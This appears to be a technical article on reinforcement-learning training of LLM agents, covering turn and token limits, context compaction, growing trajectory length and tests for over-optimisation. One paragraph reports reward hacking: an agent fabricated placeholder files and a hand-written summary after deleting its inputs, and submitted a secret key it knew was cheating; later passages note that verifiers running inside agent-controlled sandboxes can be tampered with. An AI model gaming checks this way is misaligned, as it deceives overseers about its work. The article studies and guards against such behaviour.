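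Another way to get an answer is to interrupt the model. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, normally allow 12,288 tokens for reasoning and reserve 2,048 for the solution. If the reasoning runs too long, the training code inserts a phrase that ends it and prompts the model to answer, so the verifier has something to score. A terminal harness could similarly warn the agent a few turns before the limit, but the evaluation harness would have to give the same warning, since the agent may come to rely on it.

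### Giving credit for solved but unfinished work

In *FrogNano*, Kim, Shi and colleagues (2026) used partial credit to train a 4-billion-parameter coding agent. When an attempt reached a limit on context, tokens per turn, turns or time, they still ran the tests and gave it 0.5 if it had solved the task. Every unsuccessful attempt got zero, whether or not it finished. They switched off both of *DAPO*'s rules, the overlong filter and the soft penalty, and later added a separate length penalty for successful attempts that finished.

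The effect of a 0.5 reward for a solved but truncated attempt depends on how hard the task is for the current policy. Training encourages the attempt when the group's mean reward is below 0.5 and discourages it when the mean is above, which pushes the policy to finish properly once solutions are common. Suppose that, out of eight attempts at a harder task, one finishes correctly, one solves the task but runs over, and six fail. The advantages are then +2.33 for the finished attempt, +0.90 for the truncated solution and −0.54 for each failure, so the policy still learns from the truncated solution.

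In four of their five training rounds, Kim and colleagues aimed for tasks that the policy solved about half the time. In a group of attempts at such a task, one scored 0.5 gets an advantage close to zero, so the rule mostly keeps training from penalising good work and only occasionally makes training reward it.

The final agent finishes more often than the model it started from. In a harness it had not seen in training, it reached the 150-turn cap in 9.8% of attempts, compared with 31.6% for the starting model. It never overflowed its context, while the starting model did so 26 times. A recipe without a specific penalty for truncation can therefore still produce an agent that stops in time. It's unclear whether the 0.5 was responsible, because no comparison run used a different value, and the length penalty and general improvement also pushed towards finishing.

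The rule requires a verifier that can safely score unfinished work. An agent stopped halfway through an edit may leave a file that passes weak tests by accident. If the reward is based on the fraction of tests passed, giving truncated attempts only part of the reward they would get by finishing maintains some incentive for the agent to stop before the limit.

### When the limit causes the plateau

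None of these rules helps much if the limit or the harness is wrong. Kim and colleagues first used a harness that required a dedicated command to finish. Their small starting model reached the turn limit in about 96% of attempts, often without ever giving the command. They then switched to a simpler harness that ends the attempt when the model replies without calling a tool, and the share of tasks the model solved rose from 8.3% to 37.2% before any training. A larger model solved 66.5% with both harnesses, so only the small model had trouble with the first one.

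A limit that is too tight can also produce the same signs as over-optimisation. Shang and colleagues, for example, began training their agent with a limit of 8K tokens. Over 300 steps, the average response grew from about 1,000 to 4,000 tokens, and the share of attempts truncated at the limit passed 10% several times before falling again. By the end of the stage, that share had settled near 10%, and both training reward and evaluation scores had levelled off.

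They then raised the limit to 12K. The average response grew to about 6,000 tokens, and the AIME 2024 score rose from 72.1% to 77.0%. The cap had probably caused at least part of the plateau, because the same reward and problems produced further gains under the higher limit. The evidence isn't conclusive, since no run continued at 8K for comparison, and the AIME 2025 score rose only from 64.2% to 64.8%.

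The evaluation allowed up to 30K tokens per response, so it did not cut the agent off at 8K. The training limit had restricted what the policy could learn. If a developer evaluates an existing checkpoint with a larger limit and sees no improvement, the training limit may still be the cause of a plateau. Finding out may require a short stretch of training at the larger limit.

A third stage on harder problems, with up to 15 turns instead of 10, brought the scores to 80.6% and 69.8%. Further training then made both the policy and the reward collapse. Shang and colleagues tried several changes, including a longer limit and more tool calls, but none of them helped, even though more room had helped earlier when the cap was the constraint.

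Starting with a short limit saves computation. The Skywork researchers compared a run that kept a 16K limit throughout with one that used 8K for the first 540 steps and 16K afterwards. Both reached about 60% on AIME 2024, and the staged run saved about 100 hours of training over 1,000 steps.

*Breaking Training Bottlenecks* found that training models to write code with a small initial limit made their responses shorter and less varied, and that this effect persisted after the limit was raised. The effect was worse with tighter limits and longer periods under them, and beyond a certain point the models hardly recovered. Together, these results favour raising the limit soon after held-out scores level off and truncation stops falling, instead of waiting for a long plateau.

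### Letting the agent continue

For agents, old tool output often takes up most of the context. In *Beyond Turn Limits*, Tang, Xiang and colleagues (2025) found that tool replies to web-search agents were typically 5 to 10 times as long as the model's own messages. A 32K-token context was full after 10 to 15 turns. In many failed attempts, the agent had not found the answer and was still searching when the context ran out.

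Their solution is a sliding window. Once five tool replies have accumulated, the harness replaces the oldest with a short note saying that the output was skipped and that the agent can run the tool again. It keeps all of the model's own messages. This lets an agent take nearly 100 turns within 32K tokens.

They compared the window with two alternatives on BrowseComp, a set of hard web-research questions, using a 120-billion-parameter model without further training:

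| Context limit | No management | Summaries | Sliding window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32K | 9.0% | 10.0% | 33.3% |
| 64K | 23.7% | 25.3% | 33.3% |
| 128K | 30.3% | 31.6% | 33.3% |

At 32K, the window cut the failure rate from 91% to about 67%, so lack of context space accounted for roughly a quarter of the failures. Raising the context limit had almost the same effect as managing the context, so the window's main advantage is that it works with a much shorter context. Terminal agents may benefit less from the window, because an early error message or file listing can matter many turns later.

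When training with a window, the update for each message should use the same version of the history that the model saw when it wrote that message. Tang, Xiang and colleagues split each trajectory into several sequences, one for each state of the window, and train on each message exactly once. A trajectory with 60 tool calls becomes 19 sequences. Each sequence gets the whole trajectory's advantage, so early searches still get credit for a good final answer.

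Compaction shortens the history more drastically. In *FrogNano*, when the history reaches a set fraction of the window, the agent writes a summary of the task, its findings, the changed files, the test results and the next steps. The harness then discards everything except the system message, the original task and this summary, which cuts the context by 90% to 96%. Kim and colleagues tested this only at evaluation:

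| Compaction window | Attempts in which compaction occurred | Median number of compactions in those attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 16K | 87% | 4 |
| 32K | 51% | 2 |
| 64K | 4% | 1 |

Compaction helped most with the smaller windows, and the agent scored as well with a 64K window as with the full 131K. But only 4% of attempts at 64K used compaction, so this result mainly shows that few attempts needed more room, and is not strong evidence that summaries preserve everything an agent needs.

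Summaries can also make attempts longer. *The Complexity Trap* (2025) compared ways of managing context for coding agents. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, attempts averaged 52 turns with summaries, 50 with the full history and 44 when the harness hid old tool output. The paper suggests that summaries obscure signs of failure that would otherwise lead the agent to stop. A rise in turns after a developer turns on compaction may therefore have nothing to do with the reward.

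Both methods weaken truncation as a warning sign. An agent that can keep clearing its context rarely reaches the context limit, however much unnecessary work it does, so longer attempts show up in turns, total tokens and running time instead. The share of attempts that trigger compaction is a reasonable substitute for the truncation rate. In Kim and colleagues' evaluation, about half of the attempts would have filled or nearly filled a 32K context without compaction. If every attempt doubled in length under a 64K window, the share that trigger compaction should rise from 4% to roughly 50%, while the context truncation rate could stay near zero.

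The developer also has to check that compaction is working. Kim and colleagues found that if the compaction window is larger than the hard context limit, the agent runs out of context before compaction can start, and the harness reports no error. The log would then show ordinary truncation, even though compaction was supposed to prevent it.

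## Length, turns and scores in published agent runs

All four runs compared here improved the agent, but tool calls per trajectory doubled in one and fell by almost half in another. Yang and colleagues trained the largest agent, with 122 billion parameters, on terminal tasks. In *Recursive Synthesis for Long-Horizon Terminal Tasks*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a 27-billion-parameter agent on terminal tasks that a language model had made harder over fifteen rounds of rewriting. Ivison and colleagues' main terminal agent has 9 billion parameters. Jayadas and colleagues trained search agents with 0.8 billion parameters, and the table shows the longest of their runs that gave partial credit for overlapping words.

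| Run | Reward | Change in length | Change in training reward | Change in held-out score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, 122B | Checks passed, divided by 20 | Turns from 10.4 to about 21, tokens from 11,500 to about 18,000 | From 0.25 to 0.345 by step 50, then flat | Terminal-Bench 2.1: 49.4% to 64.0% |
| Li and colleagues, 27B | Verifier score with added shaping | Turns from about 20 to over 30 | From 0.11 to above 0.14 | Terminal-Bench 2: 41.2% to 49.4% |
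| Ivison and colleagues, 9B | Verifier score alone | Turns steady at 25 to 30, tokens per turn up for 150 steps | More tasks on which every attempt succeeded | Terminal-Bench 2.1: 20.5% to 29.6% |
| Jayadas and colleagues, 0.8B | Word overlap with the reference answer | Tool calls from 6.6 to 3.4, tokens from 6,435 to 3,694 | – | Seven question sets: 9.2% to 35.2% |

Scores in different rows aren't comparable, because the benchmarks, harnesses and limits differ. Start and end values also don't show the order of events, which matters most in the largest run.

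### A score that rose after reward and turns levelled off

Yang and colleagues began their run of about 110 steps with a model that had already gone through supervised fine-tuning, meaning training on examples of successful attempts.

| Step | Training reward | Turns per trajectory | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.25 | 10.4 | 49.4% |
| 10 | Rising | Rising | 56.2% |
| 20 to 60 | About 0.345 by step 50 | About 21 by the end | 55.1% to 57.3% |
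| 70 | 0.34 to 0.36 | Flat | 61.8% |
| 110 | 0.34 to 0.36 | Flat | 64.0% |

From step 10 to step 60 of this run, the held-out score stayed near 56% while the agent took more and more turns. A developer who diagnosed over-optimisation at step 60 and stopped would have missed a later gain of almost eight points. Training reward rose for most of that stretch, which was a reason to continue, but it had also flattened by step 60. During the later improvement, reward, turns and tokens all stayed roughly level, so none of the curves that are easy to record showed it.

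Yang and colleagues argue that their agent was not padding its trajectories, because turns stopped growing and their growth coincided with gains in reward and benchmark score. The timing only partly supports this. Turns and reward did rise together at first, and the held-out score jumped within ten steps. But the last eight points of improvement came without any growth in turns, so longer trajectories can't be their direct cause. Yang and colleagues note that both late increases came when the critic's predictions were most accurate, and suggest that the largest improvements required a good critic, but with one run this is hard to tell from coincidence.

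The reward formula helps explain how the score could rise while reward stayed flat. Terminal-Bench counts a task as solved only if the whole verifier passes, whereas the training reward adds 0.05 for each check passed. The median training task has four checks. If one trajectory in ten went from passing three of four checks to passing all four, the solve rate would rise by 10 points but the average reward by only 0.005. Reward fluctuated by about 0.02, which would hide a change that small. Tasks with many checks also dominate the average, since a task with four checks can normally earn at most 0.2 and the mean was about 0.35. Yang and colleagues similarly suggest that the policy changed which checks it passed instead of passing more. A developer using a reward like this should also log the share of training tasks solved completely.

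The growth came from extra turns. Total tokens per turn, including tool output, fell from about 1,100 to 880. Part of that fall comes from spreading the fixed prompt over more turns, but it still rules out the policy writing longer messages.

The flattening is less certain than it looks, because the published curves probably leave out the slow trajectories that the scheduler cancelled. If the roughly 48 trajectories cancelled at each step had averaged 200 turns, the true average at the end would have been about 36 turns instead of 21.

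The final 64.0% may be too high because it comes from the checkpoint that scored best on the benchmark itself. This is less of a concern because Yang and colleagues evaluated the checkpoint repeatedly and it came at the end of the run, so they did not select a peak that preceded a decline. Their agent also improved on two other benchmarks. On Long-Horizon Terminal Bench, which has 46 long tasks and gives partial credit, its average score rose from 23.6 to 27.9, with more than half of that gain after step 70. On the 100 tasks of Terminal-Bench Hard, its score rose from 28.3% to 38.0%. Li and colleagues report 30.0% on Terminal-Bench Hard for what appears to be the same starting checkpoint, which would reduce the gain there from 9.7 points to 8.

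### What the extra turns cost at evaluation

The trained agent took far more turns on the benchmark than in training. Yang and colleagues report average turns for each stage of the model, together with solve rates by difficulty:

| Stage | Average turns | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 41.1 | 100% | 56% | 20% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 31.5 | 100% | 58% | 30% |
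| After reinforcement learning | 94.4 | 100% | 78% | 33% |

Supervised fine-tuning cut the number of turns by almost a quarter and raised the score on hard tasks by ten points. Reinforcement learning then tripled the number of turns and raised that score by another three points. Because hard tasks are only part of the 89-task benchmark, those three points amount to fewer than three tasks. The score on medium tasks rose much more, by 20 points. Overall, the agent used about 63 more turns per task and solved 14.6 more tasks per hundred, or roughly 430 extra turns for each additional task solved.

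That average of 94 turns probably reflects the failed attempts more than the successful ones. Four failed attempts ran to the limit of 500 turns. If the average covers one attempt at each of the 89 tasks, those four alone contribute 22 of the 94 turns. On six representative tasks that the agent failed, it took between 164 and 473 turns and ran out of time, while another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, took between 6 and 40. But GPT-5.6 Sol had about twice as much room for input and could reason before each command, whereas Yang and colleagues had switched off their agent's explicit reasoning. More reasoning before each command should reduce the number of commands needed. Even so, Yang and colleagues conclude that a larger turn budget would not have fixed these failures, because the agent was poor at diagnosing problems, recovering from them and deciding when to stop.

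The threefold increase may be partly a product of the turn limits, which the paper reports inconsistently. In its two detailed case studies, the fine-tuned model was limited to 100 turns and the final agent to 500. If the same limits applied to the averages, the lower one could have reduced the fine-tuned model's average and exaggerated the increase. Suppose one in ten of the fine-tuned model's attempts stopped at 100 turns and would otherwise have continued to 500. Its average would then have been 71.5 turns instead of 31.5, and the increase would have been about a third instead of threefold.

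The case studies include examples of useful extra work, but they also show that a better agent may need less of it. One task requires an old version of the graphics program POV-Ray, whose usual download site no longer serves the files. The fine-tuned model identified the problem but kept retrying the dead site. Each retry added another error page to its context, which overflowed 51 times, and half of its 100 turns contained only a placeholder reply. The final agent found a working mirror and finished in 65 turns. The two models issued similar numbers of commands (92 and 86) and repeated themselves about equally often, so neither measure would have distinguished the failure from the success.

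In the other case, the agent had to write one file that runs as both a Python and a C program. Both models wrote a correct file. The fine-tuned model finished in 23 turns but left its compiled test program in the directory, where the verifier allowed only one file. The final agent took 44 turns, using the extra ones to inspect the directory and delete the leftover program. Yang and colleagues chose two tasks that only the final agent solved, so these examples do not show how often taking more turns helps it solve a task.

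### More turns and more reward at 27 billion parameters

Li and colleagues trained their agent with PPO, starting from the original model without supervised fine-tuning. Its trajectories averaged 19 to 20 turns for about the first 30 training steps, then lengthened to more than 30 turns. Reward rose from about 0.11 to above 0.14 and was highest around steps 55 to 60. Li and colleagues shuffled the tasks in each pass through the data so that every batch mixed difficulty levels, so the increase in turns is unlikely to be due to harder tasks arriving later.

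They interpret the two curves as evidence that the policy learned to sustain longer interactions and passed more checks as a result. That is plausible, but an agent that had only learned to keep retrying would produce similar curves. Turns rose by more than half and reward by a little over a quarter, so reward per turn fell. One would expect this if extra turns carried no penalty and occasionally passed another check, but also if the agent had moved on from the easy parts of a task to the hard ones.

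The final agent had better held-out scores than the original model. The table also includes a version of the original model that Li and colleagues fine-tuned on successful attempts at the same kind of task.

| Model | Terminal-Bench 2 | Terminal-Bench Hard | Long-Horizon Terminal Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 41.2% | 22.7% | 18.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 47.9% | 28.3% | 22.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 49.4% | 32.0% | 22.1 |

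Reinforcement learning came out ahead on Terminal-Bench Hard, but its lead on Terminal-Bench 2 is smaller than the variation between repeated evaluations. On the long-horizon benchmark, where learning to sustain longer attempts should help most, it did no better than fine-tuning. This weakens the case that the extra turns were what improved the agent. Li and colleagues report scores only for the finished agent, so there is no way to tell whether it had already improved by step 30, before turns began to rise. (They also give the relative gain on Terminal-Bench 2 as 20% in one place and 11.8% in another. The scores themselves imply 20%.)

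Yang and colleagues, all seven of whom also worked on this paper, give a less favourable account of experiments at the same model size. They write that rewarding the number of tests passed can make the number of turns grow uncontrollably. They observed this in 27-billion-parameter experiments and tried several ways of penalising length. They cite the paper by Li and colleagues at that point, which suggests that the experiments are related.

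The link is still unconfirmed. Li and colleagues say only that they used "customized reward shaping", and their paper and its appendices do not describe a length penalty or runaway growth. Yang and colleagues mention growth beyond 50 turns in a run with an additive length penalty, but Li and colleagues' published curve rises only slightly above 30. These may be different runs from the same project, or the published curve may show the start of the same behaviour. If it is the same behaviour, two overlapping teams interpreted it in opposite ways within about a month.

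### Longer messages in the same number of turns

Ivison and colleagues' agent used between 25 and 30 turns throughout the run, under a limit of 64 tool calls and about 65,000 tokens. The reasoning and commands within each turn got longer for the first 150 steps, then levelled off and later became somewhat unstable. This growth would not have triggered an alarm based on the number of turns, and the growth in Yang and colleagues' run would not have triggered one based on tokens per turn.

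Ivison and colleagues compare the increase to the longer reasoning that mathematics models learn, and credit it with part of the agent's improvement. The agent's score rose from 49.4% to 65.6% on Terminal-Bench Lite, an easier set of tasks. The researchers used that benchmark to choose the checkpoint, so the rise from 20.5% to 29.6% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 is more reliable evidence of improvement.

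The agent also improved on tests outside its training setting. Its score on Terminal-Bench Lite rose by 8 to 14 points in three harnesses it had not trained in. Its score rose from 46.2% to 55.3% on SWE-bench Verified, which tests software repairs, and from 72.2% to 93.3% on problems from the AIME mathematics contest, where it had learned to use the terminal for geometry. An agent that had only learned to exploit weak training verifiers would be unlikely to improve on all of these.

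It is harder to tell what the extra tokens contributed, because the researchers evaluated the agent every 100 steps and only one evaluation falls within the 150 steps of growth. They also trained models of other sizes with the same recipe. The largest, with 27 billion parameters, showed no measurable change on Terminal-Bench 2.1, going from 43.6% to 43.9%.

The instability later in the run probably came more from the optimiser than from the reward. Steadier sandboxes helped to prevent collapses, as did sampling 32 attempts per task instead of 8 and computing the model's output layer at higher numerical precision, which brought the probabilities used in training closer to those used in generation. None of these changes altered what the reward measured. When token counts become erratic late in a run, a developer should therefore check for this kind of fault before concluding that the policy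 has over-optimised.

Ivison and colleagues found some reward hacking in a brief look through the trained agent's benchmark attempts. In one attempt, the agent accidentally deleted the documents it was supposed to process. It then created placeholder files with the same names and wrote the expected summary by hand, reasoning that the evaluation probably checked only the final state. In another, it read a secret key directly from the program it was supposed to attack, described this as cheating and submitted the answer anyway. Both attempts scored zero, so neither inflated the results. Two cases from such a brief check are weak evidence of how common these attempts were, or of whether they became more common as messages got longer.

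### Agents that improved with shorter trajectories

The search agents in the last row of the first table nearly halved their tool calls while their accuracy almost quadrupled. Jayadas and colleagues chose the best checkpoint using the same seven question sets on which they report results, but the 26-point gain is too large for that choice to explain. The result may not carry over to other agents trained with the same reward. Jayadas and colleagues cite a study of larger search agents, with at least 3 billion parameters, that stopped giving answers when they were rewarded for word overlap alone.

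Software agents can also use fewer tokens or turns as they improve. Liufu and colleagues' GRPO agent solved more tasks than its starting model with 17% fewer tokens. Supervised training of Yang and colleagues' agent, before any reinforcement learning, reduced turns and raised scores.

The agents' starting points may explain why these runs got shorter while others grew. Jayadas and colleagues' agents started close to their token cap, so the quickest way to earn more reward was to finish sooner. Yang and colleagues' agent started at 11,500 tokens with room for 84,000 and often left tasks partly done, so it could gain more by continuing. On this view, an early change in length mostly reflects whether the starting model tended to stop too late or too soon. Four runs with different models and tasks can only suggest this, but it is easy to compare runs by dividing each one's average length at the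 first step by its limit.

In a more controlled comparison, Ivison and colleagues trained the same 9-billion-parameter model with the same recipe on 13 different task collections. With some of the lower-scoring collections, including one from the OpenThoughts project, the agent used fewer turns or its turn count collapsed during training, but it still improved. Training on the OpenThoughts tasks raised its score on Terminal-Bench Lite by 10 points and on Terminal-Bench 2.1 by about 2, compared with 16 and 9 points for the researchers' own tasks. Ivison and colleagues interpret the low turn counts as a sign that the tasks were too easy. However, they reported the best checkpoint from each run, which in some cases may predate the fall in turn count, so these scores do not show that the agents still performed well afterwards.

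High turn counts can also mislead in the same comparison. The agent's turn count stayed as high with a collection called Endless Terminals as with the researchers' own tasks, even though Endless Terminals was by far the easiest of the six collections they tested with Gemini 3 Flash. That model solved 92% of its tasks on the first attempt. The turn count appears to have stayed high because training discarded every task on which all 32 attempts got the same score. As the agent improved, it solved more of the easy tasks on every attempt, so the remaining tasks were the ones it still found difficult, which take more turns. By the end, each step required seven times as many attempts as it would have without discards. Under such a filter, the turn count can hold steady even if the agent has become much faster on most of its tasks.

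### Similar growth, different outcomes

Yang and colleagues report that in their main run, turns doubled and the agent improved, while in their 27-billion-parameter experiments, turns kept growing. In another of their training campaigns, turns rose from 22 to 30 because the agent's summaries of its own history were failing and it repeated work. Turns rose by almost the same amount in Li and colleagues' run, which ended with a better agent, so no threshold on the number of turns, or on how fast it rises, could have distinguished the two cases.

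Scores also changed when length did not. The held-out score in Yang and colleagues' main run rose after turns had stopped growing, and Ivison and colleagues' agent improved while its number of turns stayed constant. Length is therefore a poor guide to when an agent is improving, and a worse one to whether it is improving at all. At most, a change in length is a reason to evaluate the agent again and read some of its trajectories.

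Teams publish full curves for the runs that produced their best agents, so a developer who compares rising turn counts with published curves is comparing them mostly with runs that turned out well. This probably makes growth look safer than it is. Yang and colleagues' paper describes the runs with uncontrolled growth in a few sentences, with no curve or benchmark score, so it isn't known whether those agents got worse or just slower.

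## Telling useful work from over-optimisation, and acting on the answer

In a plateau with rising length, held-out scores stay flat during training while tokens, turns or truncation keep rising. Length alone can't explain the plateau, because turn counts rose both in runs that went well and in runs that went badly. Five tests can separate the likely causes. Their order matters because one fault can distort the results of later tests. For example, an agent that has lost track of its own work will do badly under a turn cap and fill its messages with retries even if the reward is sound.

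| Test | Sign of useful work | Sign of a problem | What to do about the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare held-out scores at an equal budget | The score rises by more than noise | The score is flat or falling | Run the other tests |
| Check the agent's memory | Repeats are no more common after compaction | The agent redoes finished work after compaction | Fix the summaries or the context limit |
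| State a turn cap | The agent solves fewer tasks under the cap | It solves about as many | Find out what the extra turns contain |
| Read and count the extra text | New information, tests that change the next step | Retries and repeated commands | Make length costly, once the grader has passed its own test |
| Regrade with a stronger verifier | The extra passes survive | The stronger verifier rejects them | Repair the verifiers and go back to an earlier checkpoint |

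### Held-out scores at an equal budget

The comparison should run both checkpoints on the same tasks, with the same harness and the same limits on context, turns and time. It should also include token use, because one agent can take twice as many turns as the other within the same limits, and so use more compute to reach its score.

Since both checkpoints attempt the same tasks, the developer can focus on the tasks where their results differ. Suppose each checkpoint attempts 200 tasks once, and the new one solves 24 that the old one failed but fails 16 that the old one solved. If the two were equally good, each of these 40 disagreements would be equally likely to favour either checkpoint, and the difference between the two counts would have a standard deviation of √40, or 6.3 tasks. The new checkpoint's lead of 8 tasks is four percentage points, but chance would produce a gap at least that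 large about one time in five. A split of 28 to 12 would be much less likely to arise by chance.

If the score has clearly risen, the run has not plateaued, so the developer can continue it and decide separately whether the gain is worth the extra tokens. If the score is flat, the other four tests can narrow down the reason.

A falling score is more urgent, but it doesn't prove that the reward is at fault. In *OpenWebRL*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter agent to use live websites and varied the number of optimiser passes over each batch of trajectories. Two passes worked best. With three, training reward stayed high while success on the evaluation tasks peaked early and then declined. They suggest that the extra pass relied too heavily on data from an outdated policy. Only the number of passes differed, so the remedy was to reduce it and leave the reward unchanged.

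### Whether the agent remembers its work

Yang and colleagues, who built the 122-billion-parameter terminal agent, had problems with compaction in one of their training campaigns. The requested summary was too long for the context budget, and 98.3% of attempts to write a full summary failed. The harness then kept only a short fragment of the history. Agents repeated work they had already completed, average turns rose from 22 to 30, and more trajectories ran out of time. The run still produced trajectories and rewards, so a developer watching only those curves would have seen the agent getting slower for no obvious reason.

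Logging whether each summary succeeds would have exposed this fault almost immediately. To find a subtler fault, such as a summary that omits test results, the developer needs to compare the commands the agent runs before and after each compaction. If the agent often reruns commands when nothing relevant has changed, mainly after compaction, the summaries are probably losing information. If repeats are equally common in trajectories that never needed compaction, the cause is something else. The developer can confirm a memory fault by restarting some long trajectories from just before the compaction, with a context large enough to keep everything, and checking whether the repeats disappear.

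The remedy is to fix the memory. Yang and colleagues point out that a length penalty would leave the failure in place. It would also push an agent that has lost the record of what it has done to stop sooner, perhaps with the task unfinished. They also warn that training on trajectories affected by the faulty memory can teach the policy to cope with avoidable information loss. The developer should therefore use the repaired harness to evaluate both the current checkpoint and one from before the fault. If the older checkpoint does as well with fewer turns, it is the better one from which to resume training.

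An experiment with the web agent indicates how much memory can matter. Yang, Wu and colleagues normally keep all of the agent's earlier reasoning in the context and discard old screenshots. When they trained the agent without its earlier reasoning, its success rate on Online-Mind2Web, a set of 300 web tasks, was 41.3% instead of 65.0%. This is a harsher change than a few failed summaries, because the agent lacked its earlier reasoning throughout training and evaluation. Still, the result shows that text that looks like padding may be the agent's only record of what it has tried.

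### Whether the task needs the turns

An agent may take 40 turns over a task because the task requires them or because the agent habitually runs one small command at a time. *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (Huang, Hua and colleagues, 2026) separates these cases by distinguishing a task's work from its depth. Work is the number of operations needed. Depth is the number of turns that must happen in sequence because the agent has to read the output of one turn before choosing the commands for the next. Creating ten unrelated files is ten operations, but one script can do it in a single turn. Repairing a service that fails with an unfamiliar error takes at least two turns, one to see the error and one to respond to it.

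Formally, depth is

D* = min over strategies π of ( max over starting states e of n(π, e) )

where n(π, e) is the number of turns that strategy π needs when the environment starts in state e. The starting states differ only in details that the instruction leaves open, such as software versions or file contents. D* is therefore the smallest number of turns that is enough whatever the agent finds.

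Nobody can compute this minimum directly, so Huang and colleagues estimate it by adding a turn cap to the instruction. The note gives the maximum number of turns and says that one response may contain several commands. It also warns that the session will end after the last turn and that the verifier will grade whatever is there. They try caps of 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80 turns, with up to two attempts at each, and record the smallest cap at which an attempt passes. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash goes first, and GLM-5.3-Flash then tries the caps below DeepSeek's result. The agent must know the cap so that it can combine commands, because cutting it off without warning would again measure its habits rather than the minimum.

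Their audit included four collections of synthetic terminal tasks:

| Collection | Tasks sampled | Tasks solved | Median turns without a cap | Share of solved tasks that pass within three turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TMax | 100 | 94 | 5 | 100% |
| SETA | 100 | 91 | 5 | 98% |
| FACET | 210 | 53 | 7 | 92% |
| RST | 200 | 58 | 7 | 79% |

Of the 296 solved tasks, 278 (94%) passed within three turns. In TMax and SETA, nearly nine in ten solved tasks passed in a single turn, so the model issued every command without reading any output. Tasks written or reviewed by people did not take many more turns, and about 90% of the solved ones passed within three.

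Li and colleagues built the RST collection for their 27-billion-parameter agent, whose turns rose from about 20 to more than 30. Most of the RST tasks that Huang and colleagues could measure need far fewer than 30 turns. However, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash failed 142 of the 200 sampled tasks, so those have no depth estimate and may be deeper. A weaker agent may also need to see intermediate results that a stronger one can predict.

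The estimate also depends on the verifier, because it measures the depth needed to pass the tests. If weak tests accept an incomplete solution, the task will look shallower than it is. Before the repair, most tasks in the TMax collection had tests that a judge model rated too weak, so some of the collection's one-turn passes may not be complete solutions.

To apply the test to a training run, the developer can take tasks that the new checkpoint solves and run them again with a stated cap equal to the old checkpoint's average number of turns. The developer also needs to rerun them without the cap, because some tasks will fail on a repeat anyway. If the checkpoint solves about as many with the cap as without it, the extra turns are mostly unnecessary.

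A policy may fail under the cap because the task needs the extra turns or because the policy is bad at combining commands. Huang and colleagues tested this skill with puzzles that a script could finish in two or three turns. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash passed all 12 of their runs under a three-turn cap, but the older DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which worked through the steps one or two turns at a time, passed none. The developer should also give the failed tasks to a model known to combine commands well. If that model passes under the cap, the extra turns make up for the policy's weakness at combining commands. If it fails too, the task may well need the extra turns, and the developer should keep the larger budget.

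A tight turn cap is useful for diagnosis, but it may not save money. On tasks they passed in one turn, the models wrote 1.98 times as many tokens under the one-turn cap as without a cap, but about the same number of command lines. They had replaced looking at the environment with reasoning about it. An agent that never reads the output also can't notice when a command fails, which matters more on a real system than on a benchmark.

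### What the extra tokens contain

Reading trajectories is slow, so Yang, Wu and colleagues combined it with automatic counts. They noticed several recurring habits in long responses and wrote text-matching patterns for four of them: summarising past attempts ("I've tried", "so far"), diagnosing a blocked page ("CAPTCHA", "403 forbidden"), planning another retry ("one final approach") and checking the task's conditions one by one ("meets the requirements"). They counted how many of the agent's steps matched each pattern as training progressed.

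| Type of step | Share of steps, early | Share of steps, late | Tokens per step, early | Tokens per step, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of past attempts | 14.5% | 21.4% | 332 | 542 |
| Diagnosis of a blocked page | 14.2% | 23.7% | 273 | 440 |
| None of the four patterns | – | – | 282 | 325 |

The agent summarised its past attempts about as often per trajectory as before. The share of steps containing these summaries rose because trajectories shortened from 14.0 steps to 8.9. Multiplying the share by the number of steps gives about 2.0 summaries per trajectory early on and 1.9 later. The summaries did get longer, and the tokens spent on them rose from roughly 670 to 1,030 per trajectory even though the average trajectory shrank from 10,900 tokens to 7,900. A developer who counts patterns should therefore report both the share of steps and the count per trajectory.

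Yang, Wu and colleagues interpret the change as the agent saving its longer reasoning for important steps. This is plausible because the agent's success rate rose over the same period and removing its earlier reasoning did so much harm, but the counts alone can't establish it. The phrase "I've tried" can introduce a new approach or the same one again, and a step can match several patterns. The agent may also mention blocked pages more often because of problems with the websites. When the researchers examined 100 failed trajectories from the final agent, access and environment problems accounted for 51.

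The developer therefore also has to read a sample of attempts, ideally from both checkpoints on the same tasks, with solved and failed attempts kept apart. The extra text is useful if it changes what the agent does next. For example, a turn spent running a test is useful if the test reveals a bug that the agent then fixes, but a third identical download attempt is not.

For a terminal agent, the developer can measure this more directly by saving a copy of the container after every turn, running the verifier on each copy later, and finding the last turn at which another check passed. Any turns after that were for confirmation or wasted. A few such turns are normal because the agent can't see the verifier, but if they account for most of the growth in turn count, the additional turns are not solving anything. In that case, a length penalty is justified if the reward is otherwise sound.

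### Whether the extra passes survive a stronger grader

Training reward can rise because the policy solves more tasks or because it has found more ways to pass the verifier without solving them. To distinguish these, the developer can save the finished work from an earlier and a later checkpoint, regrade it with stronger tests that the policy has never trained against, and compare the share of verifier-approved attempts that the new tests reject. If that share is 10% at both checkpoints, the training verifier is imperfect but the gain is real. If the share grows, at least part of the gain comes from the verifier's errors.

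A poor grader can make training reward misleading, as Yang, Wu and colleagues found when they trained a web agent. The reward came from a model that judged whether the agent had completed its task. Training reward was higher when the judge was an off-the-shelf 8-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-VL-8B, than when it was GPT-4.1, but success on the evaluation tasks was substantially lower. They then trained another 8-billion-parameter judge on 12,500 trajectories labelled by GPT-4.1. With this judge, the final agent's average success rate on three benchmarks was 68.3%, compared with 68.4% when GPT-4.1 was the judge.

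They also checked the new judge separately on 500 trajectories from different stages of training, where it agreed with GPT-4.1 89.8% of the time. Sampling from different stages matters because a judge that works well on early trajectories may fail on behaviour the policy learns later. Since GPT-4.1 is also a model, a person should check some of the cases where the two judges disagree.

The regrading should happen in a fresh container. Yang and colleagues run each verifier inside the sandbox that the agent controls, with nothing to detect tampering. They propose making the test files read-only and verifying their checksums. Without such protection, even strict tests could run in an environment that the agent has altered.

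### An invented run, from the first test to the verdict

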